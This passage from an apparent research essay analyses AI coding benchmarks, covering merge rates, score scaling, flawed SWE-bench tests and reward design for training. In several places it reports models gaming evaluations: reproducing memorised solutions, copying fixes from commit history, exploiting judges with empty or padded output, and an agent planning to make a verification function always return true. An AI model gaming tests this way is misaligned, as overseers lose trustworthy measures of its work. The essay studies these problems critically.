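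Devin's acceptance rate probably rose less than the weekly trend suggests. Projects accepted 61.6% of its pull requests over the whole period and 68.0% in the last 11 weeks. If those weeks contain between a third and half of its pull requests, the earlier rate was between 55% and 58%, so the gain was about 10 to 13 points. The weekly trend weights quiet and busy weeks equally, which could account for the difference.

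Devin's work shifted by 9.8 points towards new features, which Pinna and colleagues consider harder, so they suggest that the measured rise may understate its progress. This is doubtful because, in their data, projects accepted about 66% of both features and bug fixes across all agents, but only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes. If features replaced bug fixes, the shift would have raised Devin's acceptance rate by about two points without any improvement in the agent.

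Acceptance also varied with the type of task, from 84.0% for housekeeping chores to 55.4% for performance improvements. Projects accepted 71.2% of refactorings but only 66.0% of bug fixes, the kind of work that SWE-bench grades with tests. This difference doesn't disprove the idea that agents do worst where training has no tests to reward, because projects may apply a lower standard to refactorings, or developers may request only simple ones. Separating what agents are good at from what projects are willing to accept would require acceptance rates for human pull requests of each type.

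Published merge rates for Claude Code in the first half of 2025 differ by almost 25 percentage points, depending on which pull requests the researchers counted, so comparing studies doesn't show a trend either.

| Study | Pull requests counted | Claude Code's merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Closed, with a matching one by the same author | 83.8% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Closed, with a review or comment by someone else | 71.9% |
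| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | All, including those still open | 59.0% |

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merge rates by quarter and interprets the pattern as developers and agents gradually adapting to each other. Developers learn to write better prompts and to recognise which output is worth submitting. This could raise merge rates even if the model stayed the same.

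He and colleagues' longer record doesn't show whether better models raised output, although three new versions of Claude came out during the study. They added a step to their statistical model for each release to see whether output jumped, and tested the method with an invented release in August 2025, when none of the three came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, probably because tool use was rising throughout. The company's logs also don't record which model each developer used. He and colleagues doubt that recording this would be enough to isolate the effect, since developers took up each release over several months while also using the tools more.

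## How measurement could make judged tasks look slower

A model could improve equally at writing code and at choosing between proposals, yet its published scores might show a larger gain at writing code. Lucky guesses raise a weak model's score on multiple-choice tasks, and an inconsistent answer key lowers a strong model's score, so both shrink the measured gain. The choice of scale can also change which of two gains looks larger. SWE-Lancer allows a rough estimate of these effects because OpenAI scored the same models on both its coding tasks and its proposal-choice tasks.

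### Guessing floors and agreement ceilings

Suppose a benchmark has 100 manager tasks with four proposals each. A model that picks at random gets about 25 right, so the guessing floor is 25%. If the managers who made the recorded choices picked the best proposal only 80% of the time, the agreement ceiling is 80%.

One way to estimate the ceiling is to have several experts choose independently. If two managers each find the best proposal 80% of the time, both would find it in 64% of cases. They would agree slightly more often than that because they would sometimes choose the same wrong proposal.

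Let $g$ be the floor, $c$ the ceiling, and $q$ the share of tasks on which the model really identifies the best proposal. If it guesses on the rest, its score is

$$s = cq + g(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{s-g}{c-g}.$$

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 80%, an older model that identifies the best proposal on 20% of tasks scores 36%, and a newer one that does so on 40% scores 47%. The newer model identifies the best proposal twice as often, but its score is only 11 points higher. METR's normalised merge rate uses the same formula with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 68%. The incomplete reference comments in code review benchmarks also act as a ceiling, which can fall as models find more problems that the human reviewers missed.

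### Percentage points and log-odds

In percentage points, a rise from 8% to 18% is as large as a rise from 45% to 55%, although in the first case the model more than doubles its successes. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

Log-odds are a natural choice if a score depends on the difference between a model's capability $C_m$ and a benchmark's difficulty $D_b$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this assumption to put many models and benchmarks on one scale. With a logistic curve, it means that

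$$L(s) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b).$$

Replacing a model of capability $C_1$ with one of capability $C_2$ raises the log-odds by $\alpha_b(C_2 - C_1)$. The benchmark's difficulty cancels out, so gains on easy and hard benchmarks become comparable. But the gain still depends on the slope $\alpha_b$, which varies with the spread of task difficulty. If a benchmark mixes trivial tasks with nearly impossible ones, its slope is low, so the same improvement in a model raises the score less.

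### The SWE-Lancer gains after correction

Between GPT-4o and deep research, scores rose from 8% to 46% on the IC tasks and from 37% to 51% on the manager tasks. In log-odds the gains are 2.28 and 0.57, a ratio of about 4. If we assume a 25% floor and an 80% ceiling for the manager tasks, the log-odds of $q$ are $\ln\frac{s-g}{c-s}$, and the manager gain becomes

$$\ln\frac{0.51-0.25}{0.80-0.51} - \ln\frac{0.37-0.25}{0.80-0.37} \approx -0.11 + 1.28 = 1.17.$$

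The ratio falls to about 2. Both the floor and the ceiling are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumed floor | Assumed ceiling | Manager gain in log-odds | IC gain divided by manager gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| 0% | 80% | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 80% | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| 22.7% | 99% | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| 27.3% | 99% | 1.15 | 2.0 |
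| 27.3% | 80% | 1.29 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 55% | 2.28 | 1.0 |

The floor matters more than the ceiling, and there is good evidence for its value. Tan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Manager*, sorted the 265 public manager tasks by number of proposals. There are 39 tasks with two proposals, 61 with three, 36 with four, 57 with five, and 72 with six or more. If the tasks in the last group average about $n$ proposals, random picking would score roughly

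$$\frac{39/2 + 61/3 + 36/4 + 57/5 + 72/n}{265}.$$

This gives 27.3% if $n$ is 6 and approaches 22.7% as $n$ grows, so 25% was a reasonable assumption.

The assumed ceiling of 80% looks too low. According to Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, experienced engineers agreed with 99% of the original choices in a validation study. The ceiling is close to 99% if they chose independently, but they may have accepted the recorded choices too readily if they saw them first. Tan and colleagues studied 339 similar decisions in other GitHub issues and found 14 in which maintainers had used delivery speed to break a tie. A model might be unable to predict such choices from the proposals. The researchers excluded issues in which the reviewer gave no clear reason, so unpredictable choices may be more common than this sample suggests.

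The two gains would be equal only if the ceiling were about 55%. That seems unlikely, because a small model that Tan and colleagues trained to choose proposals already scores 53%, which would be almost perfect under that ceiling. Guessing and inconsistent managers therefore probably explain only about half of the fourfold ratio.

The remaining difference is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-4o scored only 12 points above the assumed floor, so small errors in its score greatly change the corrected gain. With a 25% floor and an 80% ceiling, the standard error is about 0.4 for the manager gain and about 0.3 for the IC gain. The two gains differ by 1.1, which is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. If GPT-4o's true manager score is the 46% that Inspect Evals measured on 100 tasks, the corrected manager gain falls to 0.37 and the ratio rises to about 6.

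Faulty IC tasks could also widen the gap. If the 40 IC tasks that OpenAI later excluded were already impossible to run in early 2025, the highest possible score on the IC half would have been about 83%, and the gain on that half would rise to 2.45.

The slopes could still account for the whole remaining difference. If the IC half has twice the slope of the manager half, a corrected ratio of 2 means that the models improved equally on both halves. Researchers can't separate the slope from the rate of improvement using overall scores alone. They would need each model's results on individual tasks to estimate how widely the tasks differ in difficulty.

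### A newer pair of scores

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5 gave only its earnings on the IC tasks, but Tan and colleagues ran the model on both the IC and manager tasks. It solved 48.5% of the IC tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. On the manager tasks, it chose correctly 44.2% of the time from the text alone and 47.2% when it could also read the code.

Neither manager score exceeds the 51% that deep research had reached six months earlier. Scores flatten only near a ceiling, so a ceiling of 80% or more can't explain why a newer model did no better. Deep research may have benefited from web browsing, and the two teams used different setups. GPT-5's IC score in this setup was also barely higher than deep research's 46%, so these runs don't show slower progress on manager tasks than on IC tasks.

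### How much the scale matters

Before any correction, switching from percentage points to log-odds makes the manager tasks look worse relative to the IC tasks, because the IC scores started near zero, where the same percentage-point gain is a larger gain in log-odds.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) proposes another scale, based on the error rate per token. Its argument is that benchmark scores are a transformation of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is this error rate, and that $\log(1/\epsilon)$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and a model fails if it makes a single mistake. Its chance of success is then $p = (1-\epsilon)^T$, and for small $\epsilon$

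$$\ln(1/\epsilon) \approx \ln T - \ln(-\ln p).$$

The length $T$ cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks, so we can calculate the gain from scores alone.

| Scale | IC gain divided by manager gain, uncorrected | With a 25% floor and an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Error rate per step | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The IC tasks improved more on all three scales, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the scale. With the same scores, someone could report 4.0 to emphasise the gap or 1.5 to play it down.

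METR's published averages and yearly gains for its double-graded patches imply that test passes rose by about 1.15 log-odds a year and merges by about 0.83, using the 68% ceiling. On this scale, test passes rose 1.4 times as fast as merges, compared with 2.2 times in raw percentage points. The original difference was only suggestive, so measurement could plausibly explain all of it.

The scoring scale can also hide a slowdown. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) compares models' average benchmark scores with factor scores, which estimate an underlying ability from the pattern of results. Among the strongest models, the factor scores rose more slowly than the averages, and many models ranked next to each other did not differ significantly.

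Even two versions of the same benchmark can give different rates of progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines seven systems that METR tested on both versions of its time-horizon benchmark. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A modest difference between rates on two unrelated benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that models improved faster at one kind of work.

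### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Scores on test-graded benchmarks need correcting too. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks examined.

Many of the flawed tests reject working code. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, users wanted its diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails immediately. In a SymPy task, the issue describes one missing solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other issues that the original pull request fixed.

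The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of them legitimately, SWE-bench Verified had a ceiling of about 84%. Measured against that ceiling, the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a gain of 1.25 in log-odds instead of 0.35. The apparent slowdown in the benchmark's last months could therefore be a ceiling effect.

But models passed some of these tasks, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their golden patches.

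Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in the benchmark's last six months. Older models may have solved some of them too, so we can't attribute the whole rise to memory.

OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The flaws in the two benchmarks bias scores in different directions.

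| Flaw | Where it occurs | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% of the audited tasks in Verified; also in Pro | Lowers |
| Tests cover extra features that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% of the audited tasks in Verified; also in Pro | Lowers |
| The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour | Pro | Lowers |
| Tests barely check the requested feature | 4.1% of Pro by the agent-assisted review, 9.4% by the engineers | Raises |
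| The model saw the task or its solution in training | Verified; less often in Pro | Raises |
| The model copies the solution from the project's commit history | Pro | Raises |

The last of these flaws led Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, to drop SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

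OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. Tests that accept bad patches would mostly be among the 362 tasks the audit left out. METR's maintainers found such cases when they rejected patches that passed the tests but did not fix the bug.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, means the model passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agent-assisted count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. At most 30 of those passes could be due to weak tests. On the other 26 or more, the model must have met a requirement that the prompt omitted or misrepresented, whether by luck, memory or copying.

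Broken tasks can't account for most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. In the worst case, the best model at launch solved only sound tasks and the best model in June 2026 passed every broken one. The score on sound tasks would still have risen from 32% to 73% using the agent-assisted count of broken tasks, or from 35% to 70% using the engineers' higher count. Memorised or copied solutions could also have inflated the scores on sound tasks, though OpenAI found far less evidence of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

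A benchmark flaw matters most to a comparison of rates when its effect changes over time. An impossible task lowers every model's score equally. But later models can learn from more recent public data, which is more likely to include a benchmark's solutions. This inflates both the scores and how quickly they rise, so test-graded progress looks faster than it was.

### Unequal effort to get good scores

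Developers and researchers have put far more work into finding good ways to run models on SWE-bench than on most judged benchmarks. Because tests are easy to rerun, a developer can try a hundred prompts or scaffolds on the same coding tasks in a few days. On a judged benchmark, the developer would need people to read a hundred new sets of answers, or would have to rely on a model judge.

Scaffolds have changed along with the models. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless, then switched to an internal one designed for repeated editing and debugging. The rise in scores from o1 to o3 therefore includes the effect of a new scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026. The main leaderboard on SWE-bench's website lists simple agents alongside systems that make several attempts and review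 them, so the site has a separate "Bash Only" track for comparing the models themselves. CAIS also uses a uniform setup to test all models on SWE-bench Pro.

A better workflow can also add several points outside SWE-bench without a better coding model. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 48.5% of SWE-Lancer's IC tasks alone and 55.6% when it followed a plan that GPT-5 had combined from three models' proposals. GPT-5 earned $70,625 on the IC tasks in the researchers' simple scaffold, compared with the $112,000 that OpenAI reported. OpenAI may have used a slightly different set of tasks, but its setup probably explains much of the difference.

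Formatting failures like o4-mini's on the manager tasks can also occur on test-graded tasks. OpenAI suspected that confusion over tool formats had lowered o3-mini's score on a test-graded benchmark built from the company's own pull requests. Unequal tuning could explain a gap of several points between the two kinds of task, and perhaps more when one kind gets a much better scaffold. Measuring its effect would require putting the same effort into tuning for both.

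Judged benchmarks are also newer and mostly cover only a few models, so their trends can change direction when researchers add another.

### Noisy judges and changing standards

Reported improvements on model-judged benchmarks are often too small to distinguish from error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collects 157 comparisons from papers that claim an improvement on such a benchmark. The benchmarks include MT-Bench, which tests conversation, so the finding is not specific to software. Scores on one scale with a fixed range convert to a scale from 0 to 5 by the formula

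$$\delta_{0-5} = \delta \times \frac{5}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}.$$

A gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, converts to 0.11. Across the 60 comparisons that allow this conversion, the median improvement is 0.28 points, about the size of the measurement error. Error this large could hide real progress or show progress that did not happen.

Unlike random error, which hides a trend, a change in reviewers' standards can bias it. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of an older model's patches. A year later, they would accept 50% of a newer model's patches by the same standard, but they now expect thorough tests with every change and accept only 44%. The measured improvement is 4 percentage points instead of 10. Standards can also become more lenient, as may have happened at the company where He and colleagues found that people reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests.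 Giving reviewers the older model's patches again, mixed with the newer ones, would show how much their standards had changed.

### What a fair comparison would need

In METR's March 2026 study, tests and maintainers both graded the same patches. A stronger version would use new issues that had never been public, so no model could have memorized the fixes. Before running any model, engineers would check that the tests accept different correct solutions and reject incomplete ones.

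The study would also need at least six successive models from one developer, released over two years or more. The researchers would run them all in the same scaffold, with the same limits on time and computing power, and tune the prompts on separate practice issues. They would work as hard to get patches that maintainers like as to get patches that pass the tests. A second set of runs would add the project's conventions to the prompt, to measure the effect of missing context.

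At least two maintainers would read every patch, including those that failed the tests, without knowing which model wrote it or when. The set would include human patches to estimate the ceiling, and some patches would appear twice to measure each reviewer's consistency. If the study later added new models, reviewers would regrade some of the old patches each time. These would serve as the common anchors that *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends for linking versions of a benchmark. The anchors should cover a wide range of scores and more than one family of models.

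The researchers would choose the scale and the corrections before seeing results, and publish the grade for every patch. Others could then estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty and check whether the conclusion holds in both percentage points and log-odds.

Such a study would need many more reviews than METR's. METR estimated a difference of 9.6 points a year from 95 issues, with a standard error of 5.5. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of issues, the new study would need about 280 issues for that difference to be three times its standard error. With six models and two readings per patch, maintainers would have to complete 3,360 reviews, compared with 296 in METR's study.

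An easier first step would be to run the same six models on both halves of SWE-Lancer and have several engineers choose proposals for a sample of the manager tasks without seeing the recorded answers. The engineers' choices would replace the assumed ceiling with a measured one. Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, though.

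## Training experiments and the timing of gains

Even a perfectly measured trend can't show why models improved, because developers change many things at once. A new model may have more pre-training data, different rewards, a better scaffold and more computing time for each task. If test-graded scores rise faster than judged ones, any of those changes could be the cause.

Training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards would isolate the effect of the reward. The table uses people's grades of the code to compare a copy trained only on test results with one also trained on a model judge's ratings of code quality.

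| Copy trained on tests alone | Copy also trained on a judge's ratings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People rate its code higher than before | People rate it about as high | Skills learned from test rewards transfer to judged work |
| No change | People rate its code higher | The reward mattered, but judged work was never out of reach |
| No change | The judge rates its code higher, but people don't | The model learned to exploit the judge's errors |
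| No change | Neither the judge nor people rate it higher | The ratings are too noisy to learn from, or the model lacks some ability or information |

Most published experiments use only part of this design. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Of the 124 that trained models, 114 measured whether the code was correct, but only 15 measured any quality that the training did not target.

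### One training loop, step by step

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained the same model with four different rewards. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, and it worked on real software issues in the OpenHands scaffold. When the reward combined tests with a model judge, each round of training went as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at one issue. In each attempt it searches the code, edits files and runs commands.
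2. A program runs the fail-to-pass tests on each patch.
3. The judge reads the whole attempt and predicts whether it resolved the issue, answering only YES or NO. Its score $s$ is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.
4. A program computes the reward, which is $1+s$ if the tests pass, $s$ if the patch fails them, and $s-0.5$ if the model did not finish.
5. The training procedure makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely, and the loop moves on to the next issue.

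The table applies these rewards to four invented attempts at the `kernS` bug. The weights come from the simple update rule that subtracts the average reward. Shum and colleagues used a variant that is more stable for this type of model.

| Attempt | Judge's score | Combined reward | Weight with tests only | Weight with combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
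| Passes the tests | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fails the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Does not finish | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The judge only ranks attempts that have the same test result. Its score never exceeds 1, so it can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one. Its ranking matters most when all attempts pass or all fail, because tests alone then give the model nothing to learn from.

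On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 54.8% of the issues after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests only. A 3-point difference on 500 issues could be due to chance, but the combined reward also gave the highest score on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
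| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The good judge worked about as well as the tests, but its reward still depended on information from tests. Shum and colleagues had trained it to predict test results, using attempts that they labelled by running tests. Its performance therefore doesn't show that training can do without checkable rewards. Nobody graded the patches for readability or design, so the experiment can't show how either reward affected judged quality.

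### Test rewards and the speed of code

*RLPF* (2026) measured how test rewards affect program speed, which ordinary tests don't measure. It trained Qwen3-32B, and one of the training runs rewarded only correct programs. The table gives the results on 306 tasks from families not used in training. The benchmark sets a lower and a higher standard for speed.

| Qwen3-32B | Passed the tests | Also met the lower speed standard | Also met the higher speed standard |
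|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 25 (74% of those that passed) | 17 (50%) |
| After training on tests only | 153 | 97 (63%) | 50 (33%) |

Training on test rewards alone nearly quadrupled the number of programs that were both correct and reasonably fast, so rewarding one quality can produce much more code that also has another. But the share of correct programs that were fast did not rise, and may have fallen. Similarly, METR's merge rate rose with the pass rate, while the merge rate among passing solutions stayed roughly constant. Even if the share of fast programs fell, the model may not have written slower code for any given task, since the newly solved tasks may have been harder to make fast. The comparison also started from only 34 correct programs.

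When the reward covered speed as well as correctness, about as many programs passed as when it covered correctness alone, but more of them were fast. The trained model also outperformed Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two generally stronger models, on the benchmark's main measures. The result supports the idea that models improve most at what developers reward. But a program can measure speed, so the result does not show that a reward based on opinion would work as well.

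### Rewarding code with fewer warnings

Kadam also ran experiments. In one, on readability and maintainability, he trained two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 with a reward that required a program to pass its tests and trigger no static analysis warnings. For comparison, he took four attempts by the untrained model, kept those that passed the public tests, and picked the one with the fewest and least serious warnings. He applied the same selection to the trained model, so any remaining difference came from training.

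Cognitive complexity measures how hard a function's branches and nesting make it to follow. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the code from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B, one attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
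| Gemma 4 26B, best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 26B, trained, best of four | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Training cut the number of issues by about a third compared with selection alone, but hardly changed the judge's rating. Kadam also compared the two methods on measures of security that the reward did not target. Training made a clear difference in only one of eight comparisons, which included complexity and the judge's rating. It also did not make the models better at repairing whole repositories. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 recent tasks, the larger model scored 15.5% before training and 13.7% after, and the smaller one stayed at about 10%.

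A checkable measure related to quality may therefore be a poor substitute for quality. A developer who adds analyzer warnings to the reward may get code that has fewer warnings but that reviewers like no better. However, the experiment had no copy trained only on tests, so it can't show how much test rewards alone would have raised the judge's rating. Most of the tasks were also single Python functions, which have less structure to improve than a large project.

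Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models gives some indirect evidence of transfer. Stronger models did not write faster code, but they wrote more maintainable and more secure code without being asked to, which fits the view that general ability also improves judged quality. However, the developers may have rewarded maintainability and security directly, and comparing finished models can't rule that out.

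*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) found that a model rewarded for quality but not correctness produced empty programs or programs containing only comments, which have nothing for an analyzer to flag. Its solution was to reward a weighted average of a quality score and the share of tests passed. Poorly chosen weights can still favour empty programs. With equal weights, an empty program with perfect quality would receive 0.5, while a program that passed 60% of its tests with a quality score of 0.3 would receive only 0.45.

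*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends making rewards based on preferences conditional on correctness where possible. For example, if $T$ is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a judge's rating from 0 to 1, the reward could be

$$r = T\,(1 + q).$$

An empty program then earns nothing. This works only where tests exist, though. A written architecture decision or a review comment usually has none.

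### Rubric rewards for coding agents

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to choose examples for a coding agent to imitate. The agent ran on Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance. At each step it proposed three or five possible actions, and a model judge scored them on whether they followed a sensible workflow, gained useful information, showed planning, and avoided errors. The agent then carried out the highest-scoring action. The researchers kept an attempt only if its patch passed the tests. They fine-tuned the model on 500 of these attempts, and fine-tuned a comparison copy on 500 passing attempts made without a judge.

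| Training data | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | |
| Passed the tests | 36.6% | 35.2 |
| Passed the tests, judge chose from three actions per step | 39.3% | 34.3 |
| Passed the tests, judge chose from five actions per step | 42.6% | 32.0 |

Imitating successful attempts raised the score by 8.6 points, which is direct evidence that selecting for test results can improve test-graded work. Adding the judge raised it by up to another 6 points. The 2.7-point gain with three actions could be chance, but two other versions, in which the judge compared longer stretches of work, also scored about 4 points higher than the comparison copy. With the judge's help, the agent made fewer avoidable mistakes, such as opening files that don't exist.

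It is less clear that the rubric caused the improvement, because the judge could also see the golden patch. The judge could have favoured actions that led towards the known answer, even if the rubric's criteria for good working habits had no effect. A third copy, trained with a judge that saw the patch but had no rubric, would have separated the two effects. Choosing between actions also required more computing power for each training example.

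The judge helped even when it was a weaker programmer than the agent. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger version of the agent, which solved 48.0% of the issues before training, while the judge could solve 43%. The agent scored 50.6% after training with the judge and 46.8% after training on test results alone. Recognising a good step can be easier than finding one, particularly for a judge that is given the answer.

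A developer can also use a separate rubric for each issue. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes weighted criteria about which files are relevant, what kind of edit to make, and how many steps are reasonable. For the `kernS` bug, the rubric might reward editing `kernS` itself and penalise repeated runs of a failed check.

These criteria all concern how an agent works. An agent can follow a disciplined process and still submit code that a maintainer would reject for poor naming or duplication. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* used a judge's opinion to raise a test score, but did not have people grade the patches. Its result casts some doubt on the idea that gains on test-graded coding must come from checkable rewards alone, but leaves open whether a rubric about design would improve design.

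### Training models to review code

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) tested several ways to score code review comments for use as training rewards. One reward measured how close a comment was in meaning to a human reviewer's comment, and training raised the average from 0.18 to 0.29. Another measured how well a second model could carry out the comment, and its average rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

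Training models on rewards for review can therefore raise their scores on those rewards. But each of these results measures success by the same reward used in training, and a comment can be easy for another model to carry out because it is trivial. Having developers compare comments from before and after training would show whether the reviews had become more useful.

*Sphinx* (2026) describes code review as open-ended work with no rule-based reward, which makes it easy for a model to exploit a judge. It therefore has a model produce a checklist and rewards a review for covering the items. The reward also depends on the review's length relative to a reference review, because a model could otherwise cover more items by writing more.

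The length penalty can also lower the reward for a good review. Suppose the reference review raises five problems, and the model finds those five and five others that the human reviewer missed. Its review is twice as long but covers no more of the checklist, so it earns a lower reward. Training would then teach the model to leave out valid comments. An incomplete reference of this kind hides progress on a benchmark and can also prevent it when used in training.

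Neither study tests whether training on repairs makes a model a better reviewer. Researchers could test this by running the four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Shum and colleagues trained, or similar ones, on a review benchmark such as CR-Bench-v2. If the copy trained only on tests detected more defects than the starting model, the skill would have transferred.

### How far model judges agree with people

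If model judges are good enough, developers can reward judged work at scale without having people read every attempt. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on software that agents had built from written requirements. The judge decided whether each submission broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on certain libraries, and agreed with the annotators' majority decision 85.2% of the time.

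Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Lu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.710, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%. The judge achieved 71% of the possible improvement over chance.

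The judge's readability scores also correlated strongly with human scores. But the benchmark has only 20 tasks, mostly in C++, and deciding whether a program uses a banned library takes less judgement than deciding whether its design is sound.

Kadam's results concern quality more directly. He, an engineer from his company and Claude Opus 5.5 each rated AI-written programs from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, Kadam's agreement was 0.74 with the model and 0.63 with the engineer. The model's ratings therefore matched his about as closely as the engineer's did. Maintainers of projects outside that company may have different standards, though.

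A judge that is 85% accurate can give most of its rewards to bad work when good work is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts meet a project's standards, and the judge is right about 85% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. It will reward 85 good attempts and 135 bad ones, so 61% of the rewards go to bad work. If the errors are random, training can still succeed, because a good attempt is much more likely than a bad one to earn a reward.

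Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a judge gives higher ratings to code with long comments, training makes such comments more common in the next round, and the ratings go up while the code gets no better. Kadam cites research on training with human preferences in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that some mixtures of rewards made a model's answers much longer without making them more accurate. Training can also exploit weaknesses in tests. In another experiment Kadam cites, an agent planned to make a verification function always return true.

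For this reason, agreement on existing code is not enough to show that a judge is safe to train on. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving a model's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other collapsed. The failed judge was worse at separating correct from incorrect attempts in general. It was also badly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match how often the attempts were correct. In the *SWE-RM* table, training with a poorly calibrated judge produced scores between 37% and 50% lower than training with tests.

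A judge trained on 500 examples had about seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. Tests can supply 100,000 labels with little effort, whereas METR's four maintainers provided 296 reviews. That difference alone could make a good judge of maintainability much harder to build. Records of everyday decisions might help. Atlassian, for example, labelled 50,000 comments by whether developers had resolved them, but those labels also reflect how easy a comment is to act on.

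METR argued in August 2025 that the gap between test scores and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if model judges can provide useful rewards for subjective work. The agreement figures suggest that they might. To confirm this, people would need to grade the code again after training, because the judge's scores may stop matching theirs once a model has learned what the judge rewards.

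### The acceleration around reasoning models

Experiments on small open models show that rewarding models for passing tests can raise their test scores, but not how much this training contributed to progress in leading models. The timing of that progress provides some evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the earlier results on each of four capability measures and checked how well the curves predicted later results.

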